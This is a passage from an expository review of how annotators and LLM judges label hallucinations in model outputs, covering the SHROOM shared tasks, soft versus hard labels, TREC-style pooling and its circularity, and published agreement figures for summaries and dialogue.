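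The best accuracy was 84.7%, with a correlation of 0.77. Mickus and colleagues point out that a system could score about this well by labelling the clear items correctly and guessing on the rest. If 70% of items are clear and annotators split evenly on the other 30%, that system would average 70% + 15% = 85%.

Mu-SHROOM, the 2025 edition, covered 14 languages and asked for spans instead of a label for the whole text. Its organisers again kept two sets of labels. The hard label covered every character that more than half of the annotators had marked, and the soft label gave the share of annotators who had marked each character. They scored systems against the soft labels by rank correlation over characters, and against the hard labels by overlap, or intersection over union:

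$$\text{IoU}=\frac{\text{characters marked in both}}{\text{characters marked in either}}$$

Scores well below 1 can come from disagreement over where a span begins and ends. Suppose the hard label for the Curie answer is "Paris" and "1936", which have 9 characters, and a system marks "in Paris in 1936", which has 16. The overlap is 9/16, or 0.56, although the system found both errors and flagged no others.

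*UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that had the best average rank among 43 teams. The team also labelled the English validation answers by hand. Their spans had an average overlap of 0.43 with the official hard labels, while their best system reached 0.57. These scores measure how closely the team and the system each matched one particular group of annotators, though Huang and colleagues call the result better-than-human accuracy. They suspect that they lacked the official annotators' reference material and followed different guidelines. Their system had an advantage because its prompts were tuned on official labels.

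They also tried to imitate a crowd of annotators by running five systems and counting how many marked each span. Compared with single systems, this generally raised the correlation with the soft labels and lowered the overlap with the hard labels, by about 5% each on average. Teams that want to predict how annotators will disagree may therefore need a different system from teams that want to highlight errors for a reader.

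*Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports on the 2026 edition, which concerned answers to questions about images. The best systems averaged a correlation of 0.58 and an overlap of 0.51 across four languages. Three annotators labelled each answer. In one sample item, a model's answer includes the claim that a black sheep is grazing. All three found the answer wrong, but one highlighted all of it and the other two highlighted different parts.

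Vázquez and colleagues changed the overlap score so that the target was any text that at least one annotator had marked. This generous way of keeping disagreement is risky because few of the marks overlapped. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026), by the team that led in French, Italian and Chinese, reports that 80% to 86% of the highlighted characters were marked by only one of the three annotators. In the examples the team examined, annotators had marked accurate description next to a wrongly identified detail, and correct guesses about where a photograph was taken. Disputed boundaries and strict thresholds probably account for a good part of these lone marks, but a system gets as much credit for reproducing them as for finding an error that all three annotators marked.

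### Whether the shares mean anything

Five annotators are too few to measure a share well. The standard error of a share *s* from *n* annotators is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

which for three marks out of five is √(0.6 × 0.4/5), or about 0.22. A 95% confidence interval for the share in the wider population of annotators runs from roughly 0.23 to 0.88. Even if the true share were exactly 0.6, a new group of five would label the item correct by majority 32% of the time. Systems that miss such a label may only be failing to predict who happened to be in the group.

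Small groups of annotators affect a rate for the whole dataset less, because their sampling errors largely cancel out across items. With 4,000 items and independent labels, small groups would add less than half a percentage point to the standard error of the average soft label. The problem is serious only when researchers treat the soft label of a single item as a precise target.

A harder question is whether the splits show ambiguity at all. Suppose that every item has one correct label and that each annotator finds it with probability *a*, independently of the others. Five annotators then split three to two with probability

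$$10\,a^2(1-a)^2$$

For *a* = 0.78 this is 29%. So annotators who get 22% of labels wrong would produce about as many close splits as SHROOM had, even if no item were ambiguous. Mickus and colleagues acknowledge that a larger group might have agreed more clearly. They also reviewed 200 annotations, half of them from the five fastest annotators, and judged them all sound because they could reconstruct a reason for each. This is some evidence against random clicking, but weaker evidence against mistakes, since one can often think of a reason for a wrong label.

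The image dataset behind the 2026 competition offers a better test, because the same annotators labelled different kinds of answers. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* reports that they agreed more on answers into which people had deliberately written errors than on randomly chosen answers from models. Because the annotators were the same, the difference must come from the text. The model answers may have been more ambiguous, or the deliberate errors may have been easier to see, since the writers aimed for one type of error per answer. Some annotators also found nothing wrong in answers that the writers had meant to be wrong. The paper attributes such mismatches to the subjectivity of what counts as a hallucination, but a supporter of the single correct label could reasonably call some of them missed errors.

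The annotation procedure can also create disagreement. In *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had people correct 150 Chinese answers from Mu-SHROOM in a word processor, using Google or GPT-4o to check facts. Four people rewrote each answer, and the researchers counted the text each person deleted as marked. The table shows how many tokens (short units of text) per answer were marked by at least a given share of annotators.

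| Share of annotators required | Highlighting spans | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 195 | 269 |
| 75% | 87 | 226 |
| 100% | 30 | 157 |

When all the annotators, rather than half, must agree that text is hallucinated, the amount that counts falls by 85% with highlighting and by 42% with rewriting. Part of the gap arises because four people rewrote each answer while up to six highlighted it, and unanimity is easier in a smaller group. The two groups also used different reference tools, since the original annotators had only Wikipedia.

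Liu and colleagues report average agreement of 0.756 for rewriting and 0.462 for highlighting. The highlighting figure is suspiciously low, since annotators who tossed a coin for every token would agree half the time. It may leave out the text that nobody marked. The table is better evidence and suggests that much of the disagreement in Mu-SHROOM came from the highlighting task. In one answer, the hard label covered only the first two characters of the three-character Chinese word for "producer", which cannot be defended as a reasonable reading.

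Lastly, the minority may be the only annotators who checked, as with "Paris" in the Curie answer, which had a soft label of one third. A system that correctly predicts 1 has a Manhattan distance of 1.33 from that label. A system with no information about Curie can score a perfect 0 by predicting one third, based on how annotators tend to behave. The majority label penalizes the first system even more, because it marks "Paris" as correct and so puts the distance at 2, the maximum.

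This comparison supports keeping every annotator's label, because a later reviewer can then check a passage that only one annotator marked as an error. But it doesn't support scoring systems by how closely they match the share of annotators who marked an error. When a claim has a right answer, matching uninformed annotators doesn't show that a system is right.

### Separating mistakes from different readings

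The claim about 1889 and the claim about equal shares could both have a soft label of 0.6, and hiring more annotators would not tell them apart. About 96 annotators would bring the standard error down to 0.05, but if 40% of people misread 1889 as 1898, the share would settle at 0.6 however many were asked. The Dawid and Skene method cannot tell the claims apart either, because it assumes one true label per claim and so treats every reasonable second reading as an annotator's error.

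Asking the same people again after a break would help identify slips. An annotator who has a 30% chance of overlooking the wrong year each time will give two different labels 42% of the time. An annotator with a strict threshold and one who does not know Polish history will both usually give the same label twice, so repeated labelling cannot be used to distinguish a considered reading from a gap in knowledge.

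Annotators' written reasons can help distinguish annotation errors from legitimate variation. Weber-Genzel and colleagues built VariErr NLI, the source of the inference data in LeWiDi, for this purpose in 2024. Four annotators first labelled 500 items and explained each label. They then judged whether every label and explanation, including their own, was valid.

For the claims about the Curies, one would expect the following:

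- **1889:** the annotator who misread the year sees a colleague's note that the source gives 1898 and rejects their own earlier label.
- **Foreign rule:** the explanation names the countries that ruled Poland, so the others have something definite to look up.
- **Equal shares:** annotators on both sides accept the other explanation as a valid reading, and both labels stay.
- **The Curies' research:** both sides understand the inference from the assistant but still disagree about whether it is enough. The project leader can write a rule or publish the rate under both thresholds.

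Another LeWiDi team tried an automated version of this idea, using a language model to write 128 explanations for each item and measuring how far they diverged in meaning. The system tied for first place in predicting how annotators split on the inference data, which suggests that ambiguity shows up in the reasons people could give.

Collecting human explanations takes a lot of work. The 500 items in VariErr NLI required 1,933 explanations and 7,732 validity judgments, or about 15 judgments per item, and a long chatbot answer can contain dozens of claims. A confident but false explanation may also persuade annotators who were right, and annotators who dislike backing down may defend their mistakes. A project with a limited budget could collect reasons only for claims on which annotators split, but it would miss the errors that everyone overlooked. Some benchmarks, such as FaithBench, instead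 give doubtful cases their own label.

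## The view that people should be only one source of the reference labels

If no annotator notices that Marie Curie did not die in Paris, there is no disagreement to adjudicate, and the soft label for "Paris" is 0. Supporters of a third view therefore separate finding possible errors from deciding whether they are errors. An annotator looking for errors in a long answer has to suspect every name, date and causal link, including those that sound right, while an annotator judging a single claim only has to check it against a source. If people are much better at judging claims than at finding errors, software should help propose possible errors and people should decide which ones are real.

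*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence for this. Two of the researchers separately judged whether short texts were consistent with their sources, then discussed their disagreements. Of the labels they changed, 69% went from "consistent" to "inconsistent". In most cases, then, one researcher had missed an inconsistency and accepted it once the other pointed it out. Groups of three crowdworkers also judged texts in the study. Of the texts that all three judged consistent, 38% were inconsistent according to both the original and the corrected labels.

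### Pooled assessment

Researchers who evaluate search engines have faced the same problem for decades. To calculate what share of the relevant documents a search engine finds, they need to know all the relevant documents, but nobody can read a million documents for every query. The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), an annual series of evaluations that began in 1992, uses pooling instead. Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections*, describe how it works:

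1. The organisers give every team the same documents and the same list of search topics.
2. Each team submits a ranked list of documents for each topic. Most lists come from automatic systems, but some come from people who search by hand and refine their queries.
3. The organisers merge the top documents from all the lists into a pool.
4. Assessors judge every document in the pool as relevant or not relevant.
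5. Every document outside the pool counts as not relevant.

For a collection built in 2005, the organisers took the top 55 documents per topic from each of 50 submissions. The assessors therefore judged only a tiny part of the collection's 1,033,461 documents.

The same procedure works for factual errors. Annotators and models mark suspicious claims, reviewers check each marked claim, and every unmarked claim counts as correct. Cecil and Freedman (2026) followed TREC in this way when they labelled chatbots' medical answers for *Beyond Majority Vote*. *Hybrid Pooling with LLMs via Relevance Context Learning* (2026) proposes that language models also do part of the judging in search evaluations. This saves more work, but a person no longer decides on every candidate, which was the main protection in the original design.

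### Relabelling the TRUE datasets

Nahum and colleagues used models to look for mistakes in existing human labels. They took 160 items from each of four datasets in TRUE, a collection that pairs each text with a source and a label for whether the two are consistent. GPT-4 and PaLM2, a Google model, labelled every item under four prompts, and the researchers averaged the resulting probabilities. Where the models' combined label differed from the original, two of the researchers relabelled the item without seeing either one.

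| Dataset | Texts | Labels the models disputed | Labels found wrong | Disputes the models won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | News summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| BEGIN | Dialogue replies | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| VitaminC | Claims about Wikipedia text | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| PAWS | Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

The original annotators had rejected some accurate statements and accepted some inaccurate ones. One source called Hillary Clinton the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the annotators had rejected the reply "She is the nominee in 2016." Another source mentioned a man's "twin Charles", and they had accepted a paraphrase about his "twin father Charles".

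About 13% of all the labels were wrong. But the original label was right in slightly more than half of the disputes, so replacing every disputed label with the models' label would have added more mistakes than it removed. The models were more useful for choosing which labels people should recheck. They were also more reliable when confident, and more than two thirds of the labels they disputed with over 95% confidence were wrong.

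The corrections also changed the models' measured performance. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83%, and PaLM2's from 71% to 81%. DeBERTa-v3, a small model the researchers had trained on the uncorrected data, fell from 76% to 73%, and from second to eighth among nine models on the study's main ranking. It had probably learned some of the annotators' mistakes, which counted as correct under the old labels.

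An earlier check also suggests that disagreement with automatic measures is a good guide to wrong labels. *TRUE* (Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the collection, reviewed items by how many of its three best automatic measures had disagreed with the human label. It found that the label was wrong in 35 of 80 items where all three had disagreed, 27 of 100 where one or two had, and 10 of 100 chosen at random.

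### Annotators with search tools

Software can also look things up, which helps when neither an annotator nor a model can judge a claim from memory. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) tested this on pairs of long factual answers. A model wrote both answers and the researchers inserted errors into one, so they knew which was better without relying on anyone's judgment. Their automatic annotator split each answer into facts, rewrote each fact so that it made sense alone, searched the web for it, and used the results to choose between the answers.

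Three people without special expertise also compared each pair. When they chose a winner, they matched the reference 77% of the time, but 18% of their verdicts were ties. If a coin toss settled the ties, their score would be about 72%. GPT-4o with a simple prompt scored 63% without the tools and 81% with them.

Most of that improvement did not require web search. With a longer prompt asking it to write its own answer before comparing the two given answers, GPT-4o scored 78% without tools and 80% with them. The comparison with people is also less direct than it looks, because the task was to choose the better answer, and someone who noticed an error might still have preferred the answer that contained it for its clearer writing. The experiment shows that software can beat untrained people at choosing between long answers, but it did not measure how many of the inserted errors either would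 have marked.

Tools made a bigger difference when models compared computer programs. Each pair contained a correct program and a faulty one written by GPT-4. Without tools, the automatic annotators chose the correct program in 26% to 42% of pairs, worse than guessing. Findeis and colleagues suspect that the models preferred text that resembled their own. Running the code raised the score of the annotator with the longer prompt from 38% to 72%. On difficult arithmetic problems, however, the same annotator did better without tools.

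### Automatic labels and the choice of criterion

Opponents of this view worry that researchers will use models to replace people's labels instead of just checking them. Valjakka and colleagues tested such a replacement by having seven LLM judges label the same 900 question-answer pairs as their main human annotator, who was labelling for factual correctness. Two people had agreed on such labels with a kappa of 0.81. Each judge received two prompts, one asking for faithfulness to the short reference answer and one asking for factual correctness. The table shows kappa with the main annotator for five of the judges. Each range covers the three models that wrote the answers.

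| Judge | Faithfulness prompt | Factual correctness prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.02 to 0.31 | 0.62 to 0.78 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.19 to 0.53 | 0.63 to 0.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.69 to 0.74 | 0.71 to 0.76 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.38 to 0.57 | 0.50 to 0.62 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.23 to 0.37 | 0.22 to 0.47 |

The choice of prompt could greatly change a published hallucination rate. The human annotator found hallucinations in 51% of the answers by Mistral-7B, the model with the longest answers. GPT-5.4 found them in 99% under the faithfulness prompt and in 59% under the other prompt. Under the faithfulness prompt, it mostly marked true details that the reference did not mention, as instructed. Claude Opus 4.7's rate barely changed between the prompts, so it must have marked fewer of these details than GPT-5.4 did, even when told to mark anything unsupported.

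The two prompts also differed in length and layout, so Valjakka and colleagues tested the criterion separately with GPT-5-mini. Changing only the criterion in a short prompt raised kappa from 0.41 to 0.71. Adding detailed decision rules to the short factual correctness prompt raised it by just 0.03. Even with a clear criterion, Llama-3-8B agreed poorly with the annotator on real answers, although all seven judges passed a check with six simple cases, including a correct answer with a true added detail.

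The best judges came close to human agreement on complete answers. Under the factual correctness prompt, GPT-5.4, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 had kappas of 0.79 to 0.81 on these, compared with 0.83 for the second human annotator. On the 258 answers cut off by a length limit, the three judges' kappas fell to between 0.53 and 0.58, while the second annotator's fell only to 0.75. The drop seems to come more from the answers' length than from their missing endings. The three judges disagreed with the main annotator on 4% to 5% of the shortest answers and on 18% to 19% of the longest complete ones.

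It is unclear who was wrong about the long answers. Valjakka and colleagues counted every disagreement as a judge's mistake and, unlike Nahum and colleagues, did not have the disputed items reviewed. People overlook more in long texts, so some of the judges' "false alarms" may have been errors that the main annotator missed. The second annotator's higher agreement counts against this explanation, but two people can easily overlook the same error.

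The results are a strong argument against using an untested judge as the only source of labels, but a weaker one against using it to propose candidates for review. Under the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 missed 4 of the 401 answers that the annotator had marked as hallucinated, but it flagged 778 of the 900 answers, so reviewers would have saved little work. Under the factual correctness prompt, it flagged 430 and missed 47. A project that uses a judge to propose candidates has to choose between missing more errors and reviewing more correct answers.

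### Circularity

Pooling creates a new problem when researchers use the finished labels to score the models that helped make them. Suppose 1,000 claims contain 100 errors. Annotators find 50 of these and raise no false alarms. Models A and B each find 60 but also mark 10 correct claims as errors. Whether one source finds an error has no bearing on whether another does. Researchers pool the marks from the annotators and model A, and reviewers judge every marked claim correctly.

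The annotators and model A both find 30 of the errors, so the pool contains 50 + 60 − 30 = 80. The other 20 count as correct claims, and the measured error rate is 8% instead of 10%. The researchers then score both models against these labels:

| | True value for both models | Measured for A | Measured for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 60% | 75% | 60% |
| Precision | 86% | 86% | 69% |

All 60 errors that A found are in the pool, so its recall is 60/80. B also found 60 errors, but only 48 are in the pool, so its recall is 48/80. The other 12 are real errors, but they count as false alarms and lower B's precision. The two models are equally good, but A scores higher because only A proposed candidates.

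Something similar happened at TREC in 2005. One team built its queries from documents that assessors had judged relevant in an earlier collection, and it contributed about 405 relevant documents that no other team found. If the team had not contributed to the pool, its main score would have been about a quarter lower, at 0.202 instead of 0.266. Buckley and colleagues traced the problem to the other systems, most of which gave the highest ranks to documents containing the words of the topic's title. Those documents filled the pool and left little room for relevant documents with different wording. If the models that propose factual errors are all good at spotting wrong dates, the pool could likewise fill with wrong dates, and a model that specialises in spotting false claims about causes would look worse than it is.

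Reviewing only the disputed labels has a similar effect. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a benchmark for invented code, labelled 138 responses blind to the LLM judge's output, then re-examined every disagreement with the judge. It reports that the judge matched 94% of the final labels, with a kappa of 0.91. This review could raise the judge's score but not lower it, because nobody re-examined the labels on which person and judge agreed.

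The relabelled TRUE data have the same weakness, because a correction could only move a label towards the ensemble's verdict. Relabelling raised the accuracy of GPT-4 and PaLM2, which were in the ensemble, by 10 percentage points each, and that of GPT-4o, which was not, by 9. These similar gains suggest that the corrections did not greatly favour the ensemble's members and that most of the improvement was real, although GPT-4o comes from the same developer as GPT-4 and may have similar biases.

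The 13% estimate for wrong labels is also probably too low, since it excludes items on which the ensemble and the original annotators made the same mistake. They agreed on about 458 of the 640 items. If 5% of those labels were wrong, the true error rate would be about 17%.

A second check by the same model does little to reveal such errors. For *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), GPT-5-mini labelled long factual answers from memory, without reference answers or web search, then rechecked those it had marked wrong. The researchers discarded an answer if the second check found it factual, which happened for 1.4% to 6.6% of answers. They point out that both checks relied on the same knowledge, so the low figure is not evidence that the labels are accurate.

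### Safeguards

The simplest safeguard against favouritism is to keep the models that propose candidates separate from the models being scored, preferably by using models from different developers. Where that is impossible, TREC's organisers use a "leave out uniques" test. They remove the relevant documents that only one team contributed, score that team again and see how far its result falls. In the example above, this would remove the 30 errors that only A found and leave the annotators' 50. The two models would be level again, each with a recall of 60% and a precision of 43%, but that precision is far too low because many real errors would count as false alarms.

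For four older TREC collections, the average change in this test was between 0.5% and 2.2%, about as much as scores change when different assessors judge the documents. For two cross-language search collections, it was 6.3% and 8.0%, so newcomers' scores on those need more caution. Pooling can be fair to newcomers, but it needs a large pool and varied sources. Buckley and colleagues warn that the test detects nothing if all the systems are alike. For this reason, people should stay among the sources even if they find fewer errors than a model. Cecil and Freedman's judge, for example, missed errors that their annotators had caught, and new runs of the judge scored lower than the run that had proposed candidates.

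Reviewers also need to be shielded from the sources' opinions, because a persuasive but mistaken comment from a model can lead them to see an error where there is none. Nahum and colleagues hid both labels and shuffled the items, but every item under review was in dispute. Mixing in items on which all the sources agreed would stop reviewers from assuming that something is probably wrong, and would also expose some mistakes that the sources share.

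To find the errors that every source missed, researchers have to check some of the claims that nobody marked. Soboroff's *A Comparison of Pooled and Sampled Relevance Judgments* describes something similar at TREC in 2006, where assessors judged a small pool and then a random sample of further documents. The systems ranked somewhat differently on the sample than on the pool. In the example with 1,000 claims, 910 are unmarked and 20 of those are wrong. Checking a random 200 of the unmarked claims would turn up about four errors, which implies about 18 among all 910. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5 to 46, but without the check the researchers would have assumed there were none. The checkers must look up each claim in a reliable source, because if they only read it, they will probably miss the same errors again.

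Researchers can plant errors to measure the recall of every source, including the people, without relying on anyone to find the errors first. But a planted error may be easier or harder to notice than one a model makes by itself. A source that finds 90% of planted wrong dates may find far fewer of the false explanations in ordinary answers.

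## How far annotators agree on errors in summaries and dialogue

Clearer rules and better training should raise agreement on almost any text if poor procedure is keeping it low, but if the task itself is the cause, careful annotators will keep disagreeing about the same texts whatever their instructions. Published agreement figures are hard to compare because studies use different scores and count different units, but the figures show which tasks annotators find hardest.

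Checking a short answer against a reference is about the easiest annotation task. In *Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, 2025), two people checked 150 answers from each of three question collections this way and agreed on 88% to 96% of them.

Annotators have more to check when a response draws on a source text. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023) collected responses from Llama 2, an early open model from Meta, on three tasks of this kind: summarising a news article, continuing a conversation using one given sentence of background knowledge, and describing a restaurant from a list of attributes. Three annotators marked whatever the source did not support. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) collected nearly 18,000 responses from six models, including news summaries, answers based on retrieved web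 passages, and descriptions of businesses. Two annotators labelled each response, and a third review followed if their labels differed considerably.

The annotators for *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* judged replies in real chatbot conversations against the user's message, the earlier conversation and the facts. They had no source text to check against. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) had crowdworkers mark errors in "hotel highlights", short promotional lines that a language model wrote from hotel descriptions.

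| Study | Text | Unit | Annotators per item | Year | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Short answers with a reference | Answer | 2 | 2025 | Cohen's kappa 0.76, 0.78 and 0.91 |
| CH-Wang and colleagues | Restaurant descriptions | Response | 3 | 2023 | Fleiss's kappa 0.55 |
| CH-Wang and colleagues | Dialogue replies | Response | 3 | 2023 | Fleiss's kappa 0.50 |
| CH-Wang and colleagues | News summaries | Response | 3 | 2023 | Fleiss's kappa 0.39 |
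| *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* | Replies in real chats | Response | 3 | 2025 | Fleiss's kappa 0.59 |
| Niu and colleagues | Summaries, answers and business descriptions | Response | 2 | 2024 | 91.8%, not corrected for chance |
| Niu and colleagues | The same | Span | 2 | 2024 | 78.8%, not corrected for chance |
| Schmidtová and colleagues | Hotel highlights | Span | 2 | 2025 | F1 0.28 to 0.34, or 0.11 to 0.20 if the error type must match |

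None of these figures is for summaries of conversations, where annotators would also have to check who said what.

Some of the differences in kappa shrink when agreement is measured as the percentage of responses on which two annotators agree. In CH-Wang and colleagues' final labels, 28% of the news summaries, 70% of the dialogue replies and 54% of the restaurant descriptions contained an error. If individual annotators marked errors at about those rates, pairs of them agreed on roughly 75%, 79% and 78% of responses, respectively. The news summaries have the lowest kappa partly because errors were less common in them. On all three tasks, about a third of the responses split the annotators two to one.

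RAGTruth's 91.8% is much higher. Since 43.1% of its responses contained a hallucination, that figure corresponds to a kappa of about 0.83, or 0.80 after allowing for the different error rates of its tasks. Both studies used news articles from CNN/DailyMail and found errors in similar shares of the summaries, so the articles are unlikely to explain the gap. Niu and colleagues hired graduates in English, communications or related fields through a professional vendor, at $25 an hour. The annotators saw six responses to the same source on one page, so they could read the source once and compare the responses. Besides these differences in procedure, Niu and colleagues made the task easier by choosing everyday questions and keeping only three passages for each.

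Agreement on summaries, which make up 32% of RAGTruth's responses, could also be lower than the overall figure. If the annotators agreed on 95% of the other responses, they agreed on only about 85% of the summaries.

### Why agreement falls from responses to spans

Annotators can notice the same error and mark different words. In one RAGTruth item, the source recommends having a 3D ultrasound between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy, but says the best pictures come between weeks 24 and 30. The model's output recommends going "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures", and the published annotation covers all 11 words. An annotator looking for the smallest correction could reasonably mark only "20 and 32" or only "for the best pictures", since either changing the numbers or deleting the phrase would fix the sentence.

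We call these annotators A, B and C and assume that the whole answer has 119 words, the average for answers to RAGTruth's questions. We measure overlap with Mu-SHROOM's intersection over union, counted in words.

| Pair | Words both marked | Overlap | F1 | Words with the same label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 | 3/11 = 0.27 | 0.43 | 93% |
| A and C | 4 | 4/11 = 0.36 | 0.53 | 94% |
| B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 94% |

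All three annotators would agree that the answer contains a hallucination, yet B and C have no marked word in common. They still give 94% of the words the same label, because both left 112 words unmarked. A percentage for agreement on spans therefore means little unless the researchers explain how they calculated it.

CH-Wang and colleagues found that annotators generally agreed about what was wrong but not about where the error began and ended, even though they were told to mark the smallest span that would need changing. In a description of a restaurant as "high rated", for example, one annotator marked both words and another marked only "high". Such differences hardly matter for an error rate that counts whole responses.

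Agreement on whole responses can also hide a more serious disagreement, because two annotators who find completely different errors give the response the same label. Suppose a response contains two errors, and each annotator has a 70% chance of finding each one, independently. Both annotators will mark the response as wrong 83% of the time, but they will both find only 54% of the errors that at least one of them finds. Responses with several errors are common. The RAGTruth business descriptions that contained a hallucination had 2.2 marked spans on average. A claim-level error rate based on either annotator alone would be too low, even though their agreement on responses looked good.

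### Inattention, long sources and unclear rules

The hotel study shows how unreliable careless annotators can make error annotations. Schmidtová and colleagues ran three pilots, recruited native English speakers with good approval ratings, and offered a bonus for passing two attention checks. One check was a highlight that mentioned views of the Hudson River from a hotel in Dubai. Only 24% of the annotators passed. Domain experts from the researchers' employer then reviewed 60 of the spans marked as errors and found no error in 32 of them. The researchers suspect that annotators marked details as wrong when they could not quickly find them in the description, although the instructions had encouraged them to use the browser's search function.

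The 124 annotators labelled eight highlights each, which gives exactly two labels for each of the 496 highlights, so the agreement scores include the people who failed the checks. Only about 47% of the marked spans contained a real error. Even if everyone had found the same real errors, F1 could not have risen much above 0.47 unless the false alarms also coincided. The low scores are therefore weak evidence about whether the highlights were ambiguous.

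The totals looked much more consistent. For hotels with longer descriptions, one set of annotators marked 176 spans and the other marked 154. For those with shorter descriptions, they marked 144 and 161. So two projects could publish similar hallucination rates for the same texts while mostly disagreeing about which passages are wrong.

Removing careless annotators does not remove all disagreement. For an earlier set of 120 highlights, Schmidtová and colleagues started with about 30 judgments per highlight and discarded those from people who missed an obvious hallucination. This left 19 to 22 per highlight, and the remaining annotators still often disagreed about whether there was a hallucination. But one obvious error is a weak test of attention, so some who passed may also have been skimming.

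Even trained annotators make many mistakes when checking answers against long sources. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, gave 18 annotators two rounds of training, audited their work and gave them detailed feedback. The annotators labelled each sentence of an answer against source material that averaged 9,300 characters and reached 94,000. After the training, their individual accuracy was only about 77%, which Chen and colleagues tentatively attribute to the length of the sources. When two annotators agreed, they were right 89% of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, that figure would have been about 92% with two possible labels, and higher with the four they used, so they probably made some of the same mistakes.

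CH-Wang and colleagues tested whether another professional annotator could reproduce their labels after getting access to the earlier annotators' work, completing a practice round and receiving feedback. The new annotator's labels for whole responses had an F1 of 0.89 on dialogue replies and 0.79 on restaurant descriptions, but only 0.55 on news summaries. Random labelling, tuned for the best score, would have reached 0.43 on the summaries. The researchers think the summaries were hardest because annotators had to check them against a whole article.

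Another result suggests that the labels for the summaries were not largely arbitrary. The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that predict the labels from a language model's internal activity, and the best one reached an F1 of 0.75 on the summaries. No classifier could have done so well if the labels had mostly been a matter of chance. The professional annotator probably missed some errors that the original annotators had found, or applied a different threshold for what counts as an error, and better annotation procedures could help with both.

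In dialogue, annotators also need rules for text that makes no factual claim. In their guidelines, CH-Wang and colleagues use the example of a reply to someone asking about a "turkey", three consecutive strikes in bowling. If the reply says that this is pretty hard and then explains the term correctly, annotators should ignore the opinion. If the reply contains only the opinion, they should mark all of it as a hallucination because it doesn't use the given knowledge. Annotators can follow this rule, but few would apply it without being told to.

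In another example, from the study of real chats, a user asks how to make amphetamines, and the model describes what amphetamine is. The reply is labelled a hallucination because it does not address the question, although an annotator looking for false statements would find none. The benchmark counts such conflicts with the user's input as hallucinations. They make up 85 of its 251 hallucinations, so its 31.4% hallucination rate depends heavily on this rule. Agreement was measured on only half of the 400 dialogues, where a kappa of 0.59 implies that the three annotators split on about a quarter of the replies. One annotator labelled the other half alone, so nobody can tell which of those labels the others would have disputed.

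The best evidence that procedure matters is still the experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which people who rewrote the Chinese Mu-SHROOM answers to correct them agreed with each other more than people who had highlighted the errors. Among those who rewrote answers, agreement did not differ significantly between the 59 open-ended questions and the 91 that asked for something definite, such as a list of films.

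### Agreement that goes unreported

These figures may be unrepresentative, because many researchers don't report agreement. In *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025) surveyed 64 human evaluations of hallucinations, published between 2019 and 2024 in leading language-technology conferences and journals. They found no agreement figure for 27. By their own thresholds, agreement was high in 20, medium in 15 and low in only 2.

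They suggest that researchers with low scores may have preferred not to report them, perhaps because they expected reviewers to object. The share of evaluations with low agreement would be 3% if none of the 27 that reported no score had low agreement, and 45% if all of them did. One of the 27 used a single annotator and so had no agreement to report. Seven others did not say how many annotators they used, so it is unclear whether they could have reported a score. The remaining 19 could have reported one but did not.

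Neglect could also explain the missing agreement scores. Of the 64 evaluations, 37 did not report what annotators were paid, 34 did not describe the labelling interface, and 41 did not mention any quality checks. Researchers have little reason to hide an interface, so at least some of the scores are probably missing because of the same careless reporting. The survey's data are public, so one could check whether the evaluations without agreement scores also omit most other details. If many are otherwise thorough, selective reporting becomes more likely. A chart in the survey shows only 20 evaluations without an agreement metric, so seven may have named a metric but given no result.

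Researchers can also be selective about which score they publish. For the real chats, the average F1 between pairs of annotators was 0.74, but kappa for the same labels was 0.59. RAGTruth's agreement is 92% for responses and 79% for spans. If a paper reported only the higher figure in either case, the number would be correct, but readers would get a more favorable impression of the labels.

Missing guidelines make these scores even harder to interpret. The survey found none for 18 of the 64 evaluations, and only six provided examples. One definition of hallucination asked for "no stuff that is not factual". Small details in the guidelines can change the labels. In the hotel study, calling a hotel "a local gem" was not an error, even if the description did not support it. In RAGTruth, a claim that a restaurant takes credit cards counts as a hallucination if the source does not mention cards,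 though an additional tag identifies details that may be true. It is also a hallucination if the model writes that there is no outdoor seating when that database field is empty. Without the guidelines, readers cannot tell whether annotators disagreed about the text or about an unstated rule, and another team cannot repeat the work.

Schmidtová and colleagues recommend that authors always report agreement along with their quality checks, and that reviewers not reject a paper for low agreement if those checks were sound. This would remove one incentive to leave out low agreement scores.

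### Testing procedure and task together

The evidence so far points to overlooked errors, inattention and unstated rules as causes of disagreement more often than to texts with two defensible readings. But nearly every comparison changes the texts, annotators and instructions at once. To separate their effects, researchers would need several groups to label the same texts under several guidelines.

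For example, researchers could take 200 summaries and dialogue replies and write three guidelines: a strict one, a lenient one, and one with a separate label for doubtful cases, as in FaithBench. Each guideline would go to different crowdworkers, trained annotators and domain experts, since someone who has learned one rule may keep applying it. With three people for each of the nine combinations of guideline and annotator type, the project would need 5,400 labels, compared with more than 35,000 for RAGTruth. Participants in Liu and colleagues' pilot took three to five minutes to correct an answer. At four minutes per label and RAGTruth's pay of $25 an hour, the labelling would take 360 hours and cost $9,000.

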